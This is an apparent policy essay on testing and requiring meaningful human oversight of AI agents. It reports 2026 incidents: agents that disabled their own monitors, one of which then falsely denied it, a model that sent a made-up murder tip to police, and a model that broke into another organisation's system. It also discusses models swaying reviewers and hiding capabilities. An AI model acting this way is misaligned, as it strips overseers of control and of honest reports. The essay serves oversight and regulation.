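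A human approver doesn't necessarily catch the commands that an automated check misses. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Some of the missed commands probably looked harmless to the testers too.

Real users know what they meant, and neither model can be sure of that. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. Asking "Did you also want to delete the branches your colleagues use?" draws on the user's knowledge of their intent, while asking them to approve a line of code often doesn't.

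Limits on access can help even when the agent, the classifier and the user are all wrong. If the agent has no password for the live customer database, it can't use one to delete the records, even if all three think the deletion is safe. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. However, the same limits would also stop the agent from repairing the database.

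## What oversight requirements for advanced AI should demand

Anthropic tested a replacement before it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve commands, and Waymo spent years improving its cars before it removed the drivers. Both companies removed a person from a fairly well-defined job. The most capable AI systems do work that is harder to define, and some of it brings them into contact with the software that monitors them. Lawmakers who want human oversight of such systems need to know how far the reasons for removing a driver apply here, and what to require of the overseer where those reasons don't.

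### Four conditions that driverless taxis meet

Waymo's taxis meet four criteria that make it defensible to run them with nobody at the wheel. They drive only in particular areas and conditions. When they cannot continue, they can usually stop somewhere safe. Researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and it is much lower. One company builds the driving system, runs the taxis and is accountable for what they do.

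Some AI agents can work within similar limits. If a company runs an agent that sorts bug reports in a sandbox with no network access, it knows roughly what could go wrong. But customers buy the most capable models for tasks nobody listed in advance, and tight limits remove much of what they are paying for. Without limits, an agent may encounter anything on the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

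Stopping is also less useful for an agent than for a taxi. Once a taxi has pulled over, most of the danger has passed. Stopping an agent prevents its next action but does not recall a message it has sent or data it has leaked. Stopping it halfway through moving a database may even do more damage than letting it finish. A company can make stopping safer, but it has to keep backups, delay irreversible steps and have agents work on copies before anything goes wrong.

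Comparing agents with people is harder still. Driving safety is measured in crashes per million miles, but nobody has a similar figure for an agent that manages servers or does security research. There is no obvious equivalent of a mile. Time is a poor substitute, because in ten minutes an agent might correct a spelling mistake or change every customer's account. Employers also don't know how often their own staff would do serious damage with the same access. For a narrow job, a company could compare the two by giving people and agents the same tasks and permissions and counting the harmful actions. It would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

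Responsibility for an agent is often split among the developer of the model, the company that built the agent around it, the business that uses it and the employee who typed the request. When a developer uses its own model internally, a single company is responsible. But outsiders can see least of this internal use, so they have to rely on the company to report its own failures.

The case for removing the driver therefore also applies to work that a company can confine, undo and measure. Routine approvals inside a sandbox nearly meet that description. Open-ended work with lasting effects lacks most of the conditions, so Waymo's record is no reason to remove the human reviewer there. But that reviewer may still be ineffective. If neither people nor software can catch an agent's dangerous actions, the company has to restrict what the agent can do.

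### Google DeepMind's reliance on ordinary oversight

One argument for trusting people to supervise advanced AI is that companies already supervise their employees. Google DeepMind used a version of it in a 2025 safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It assumed that people under "default oversight" can cause severe harm only if they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so an AI under the same oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked this skill.

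*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this reliance on human oversight is unjustified. Its first objection is that the safety case did not define what reviewers do, who can approve an action, how quickly anyone can intervene or how to shut the system down.

They also dispute the assumption about employees. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without anyone hiding anything. If the losses built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $100 million even if a supervisor had noticed and stopped the trading after ten minutes.

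Supervising an AI may be harder than supervising an employee. AI systems work faster and can produce more than people can review, and many copies of one model may share the same flaw. AI systems can also influence their reviewers. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues add that if AI also helps write the monitoring and logging software, the oversight is no longer independent of the system it is supposed to control.

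Knight Capital's loss was an accident, so it shows that ordinary oversight can fail badly, not that a model with bad intentions would find such an opening. The review did not measure how well DeepMind supervises its models, and the real arrangements may be better than the published description. DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses itself, and it is unclear whether it used the safety case to decide on deployment or only for research. The missing description still matters, because outsiders cannot test a human check if they don't know who performs it or what that person can stop.

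### How late people noticed in 2026

Recent disclosures give some idea of how long developers take to notice when an agent exceeds its instructions. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police criticised the delay.

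Anthropic took longer to find a more serious case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic had already found three similar incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that the scan missed a separate batch. The company came across that batch in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript would need about six years of full-time work to read all 141,000, so a search like this has to rely on software, and this one was incomplete because nobody had given the software all the transcripts.

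OpenAI published two cases much sooner, within about two and a half weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

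The effect on the supervisor is much the same either way. A supervisor who relies on alerts has nothing to respond to once an agent has switched them off, which is Bainbridge's problem of who notices that the alarm is broken. Asking the agent what it did may produce a false answer.

These cases can't show how often human oversight fails. Companies are less likely to publicise an action that a reviewer stopped in time, and some of the agents were running automated tests in which nobody was supposed to approve each step. But the cases do show that a requirement should cover how long people take to notice a failure, as well as whether they notice it, because a search in August came too late to prevent a break-in in January.

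### What the frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. All three are mainly about transparency. Under *California SB 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

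Human oversight also appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if a model contributes in one of several ways. One is by engaging in conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

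That wording could reward token review. Suppose an agent carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, and a tired employee approved every step. The developer could argue that a person supervised the attack, so it falls outside this part of the definition. The law's definitions do not cover "meaningful". A court might well reject the argument anyway, as the Amsterdam court rejected Uber's similar argument about its staff in Kraków.

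The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and also requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The threshold is high enough that the false murder tip would not have counted as a critical safety incident under either law. An agent that removes its monitor and denies it might count, but only if its behaviour showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

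Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law, signed in July 2026, as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. In the Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, annual audits begin in 2028, and the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework.

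The rules on frameworks and incident reports in these laws don't require human reviewers to catch any particular share of errors, or developers to measure what share reviewers catch. A developer could set its own standard, but it has a reason to promise little. If its framework promised that reviewers would stop 95% of planted attempts to disable monitoring, New York could fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to comply. It would be much harder to prove a violation if the framework promised only that "trained staff review high-risk actions".

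The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could discourage humanwashing. A company whose tests showed that its reviewers missed most dangerous actions could hardly call those reviewers an effective safeguard. But the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that had never tested its reviewers could try to rely on this exemption, so the rule may discourage testing.

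The European Union approaches general-purpose models differently. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) call it a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter requires developers always to assess the risk of losing control of a model and, when looking for sources of risk, to examine the degree of human oversight, among other things. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the listed sources include a model's ability to evade human oversight.

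Article 14 of the AI Act is a useful starting point because it treats oversight as something that can be weak. It describes what an overseer must be able to do, but it covers high-risk uses such as recruitment rather than general-purpose models as such.

### A candidate requirement

A better rule would apply whenever a company counts a person as a safeguard against a serious failure of an advanced AI system. Adding a reviewer would then bring duties instead of an exemption, and a company that did not rely on one would have to show what it relied on instead. The company would have to:

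1. **Name the failure that the person must catch.** Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely specify what the person is for. Barrett and colleagues want developers to keep a log of hazards and a plan that links each safety requirement to the test that checks it.
2. **Measure the catch rate with planted cases.** Yin and colleagues propose planted errors as a way to motivate reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues as a way to notice when they tire. Here they would also decide whether the company may count the reviewer as a safeguard.
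3. **Guarantee time, independent information and the power to stop the system.** This follows the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly wants reviewers who can reach a view of their own.
4. **Publish override rates**, along with the catch rate, the false overrides and the time taken to notice failures. Green would make public agencies publish evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and this extends the idea to companies.
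5. **Act on a failed test.** The company would repair the role, withdraw the system from that use, or remove the role openly. Removal would require a replacement that had passed the same test and a named party who answers for the result. Green argues for withdrawal when oversight can't work, while Brandwine's "accountability end to end" supplies the named party.

Suppose an AI company's agents make 200,000 changes to its software a year, 4,000 of which affect the systems that monitor the agents. The company defines the failure its reviewers must catch as a change that switches off or weakens monitoring. It estimates from its logs that about 40 of the 4,000 changes do this, and it decides that no more than two a year should get through. Its reviewers therefore have to catch at least 95% of these changes.

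Naming the failure that oversight is meant to catch keeps the workload manageable, because reviewers can check only the relevant changes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 4,000 relevant changes takes 1,000 hours a year. Reviewing all 200,000 would take 50,000 hours and probably cause approval fatigue.

To be 95% confident that the reviewers catch more than 95% of such changes, the company could plant 59 among the ordinary ones and see whether the reviewers stop them all. If they missed one, they would have to stop 92 out of 93. The company should keep planting changes after the reviewers pass, because reviewers who no longer encounter any may become less alert.

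Each reviewer would see the changed code and the monitor's current state, taken from a system that the agents cannot edit. The agent's own account would not be enough, since one of OpenAI's agents denied removing its monitor. The change would not take effect until the reviewer approved it, and a manager acting alone could not overrule her to speed up a late project.

If the reviewers rejected 120 of the 4,000 changes, the company would publish an override rate of 3%, which means little by itself. Suppose a later audit found that they had stopped 38 of the 40 harmful changes. The other 82 rejections would be false overrides, about 2% of the sound changes. An outsider could use those figures to judge whether the role was worth keeping.

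Now suppose the reviewers stopped only 40 of the 59 planted changes. The company might find that they had been rushing or that the screen hid the important lines, fix the problem and retest them with new cases. Meanwhile, the agents would lose permission to change monitoring software. If well-prepared reviewers failed again, that loss would become permanent unless an automated check passed the test. The company could then end the human role, but it would have to say so publicly, name the executive responsible and stop describing those changes as supervised by people.

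### Gaming the test

Reviewers could learn to recognise planted cases, for instance if the cases all arrived on a Monday. Managers could put their best people on duty for the test. A reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so the company has to count false overrides. An outside tester could prevent most of this by writing the cases, choosing when they appear and testing whoever is working.

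Making the planted cases realistic is harder. A capable model might hide sabotage better than any human tester could, so reviewers who passed the test might still miss real sabotage. Testers could ask a strong model to write the cases, but it might deliberately write them badly. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the model DeepMind tested may have hidden what it could do.

A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than a failed one. Reviewers who miss obvious planted sabotage will presumably miss subtle sabotage too, but if they catch the obvious kind, the company learns less about how they would do against a model trying to deceive them. The test is still worth having, because some reviewers would fail even an easy version, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did.

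### Catastrophes too rare to sample

We can't wait for enough AI catastrophes to calculate how often they happen. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing the system's behaviour alone. If trials were independent, it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the probability was that low.

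Planted cases avoid part of this problem, because they measure how often people stop a failure, not how often it occurs. But the number of cases rises quickly with the catch rate a company has to demonstrate:

| Catch rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Planted cases needed, if reviewers miss none |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 5 |
| More than 90% | 29 |
| More than 95% | 59 |
| More than 99% | 299 |
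| More than 99.9% | 2,995 |

A company could manage 59 test cases a year but could hardly manage 2,995, so it can show that its reviewers are good but not that they are nearly perfect. A reviewer who catches 95% of failures misses one in 20. That may be acceptable if the company can restore a backup, but not if the failure could kill thousands of people. The rule should not let a company rely mainly on a reviewer to prevent such a failure, whatever the test result. Either the agent should lack the access needed to cause it, or several independent safeguards should have to fail first. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about fast failures in industrial plants.

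The test also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Few people would have listed "sends a false murder tip to the police" as a hazard of a test on random web pages. Testers could include oddities that fit no category and see whether reviewers question them. Companies could also report incidents that harmed nobody, since these may reveal a kind of failure before it causes serious harm. The thresholds in the state laws are too high to require most such reports.

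### Who decides on removal

A company that removes its reviewers saves money and can release its products sooner. It also holds most of the evidence about whether removing them is safe. Even an honest company may read that evidence too favourably, so it seems unwise to let developers decide alone when a mistake would mainly hurt other people. For example, the Philadelphia police had no say in how Anthropic supervised its web test.

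But outside review is slow. Six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, and they completed only one round of criticism, with little contact with the company. Leading developers now release new models every few months. If every removal of a nominal reviewer needed an outside review like this, companies might keep nominal reviewers just to avoid it.

The amount of scrutiny should therefore depend on who could be harmed and whether anyone could undo the damage. A developer could decide alone to end routine approvals inside a sandbox, provided it published its tests and let users turn the approvals back on. For agents that can change the systems that monitor them or act on other people's systems, an independent tester should run the planted cases, and a regulator should be able to refuse the removal. Illinois's auditors could do some of this testing,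 since they will have access to unredacted documents. But the law would have to require them to check whether oversight works, as well as whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework.

Regulators can also make the opposite mistake of insisting on human reviewers when a tested replacement catches far more failures, because nobody will blame them for keeping a person. To refuse a company's request to remove its reviewers, they should have to provide the same evidence the company must provide, including the reviewers' catch rate. While they decide, the company could keep its weak reviewers for the few failures they stop, but it could not count them as a safeguard or give the system riskier work because they were there.
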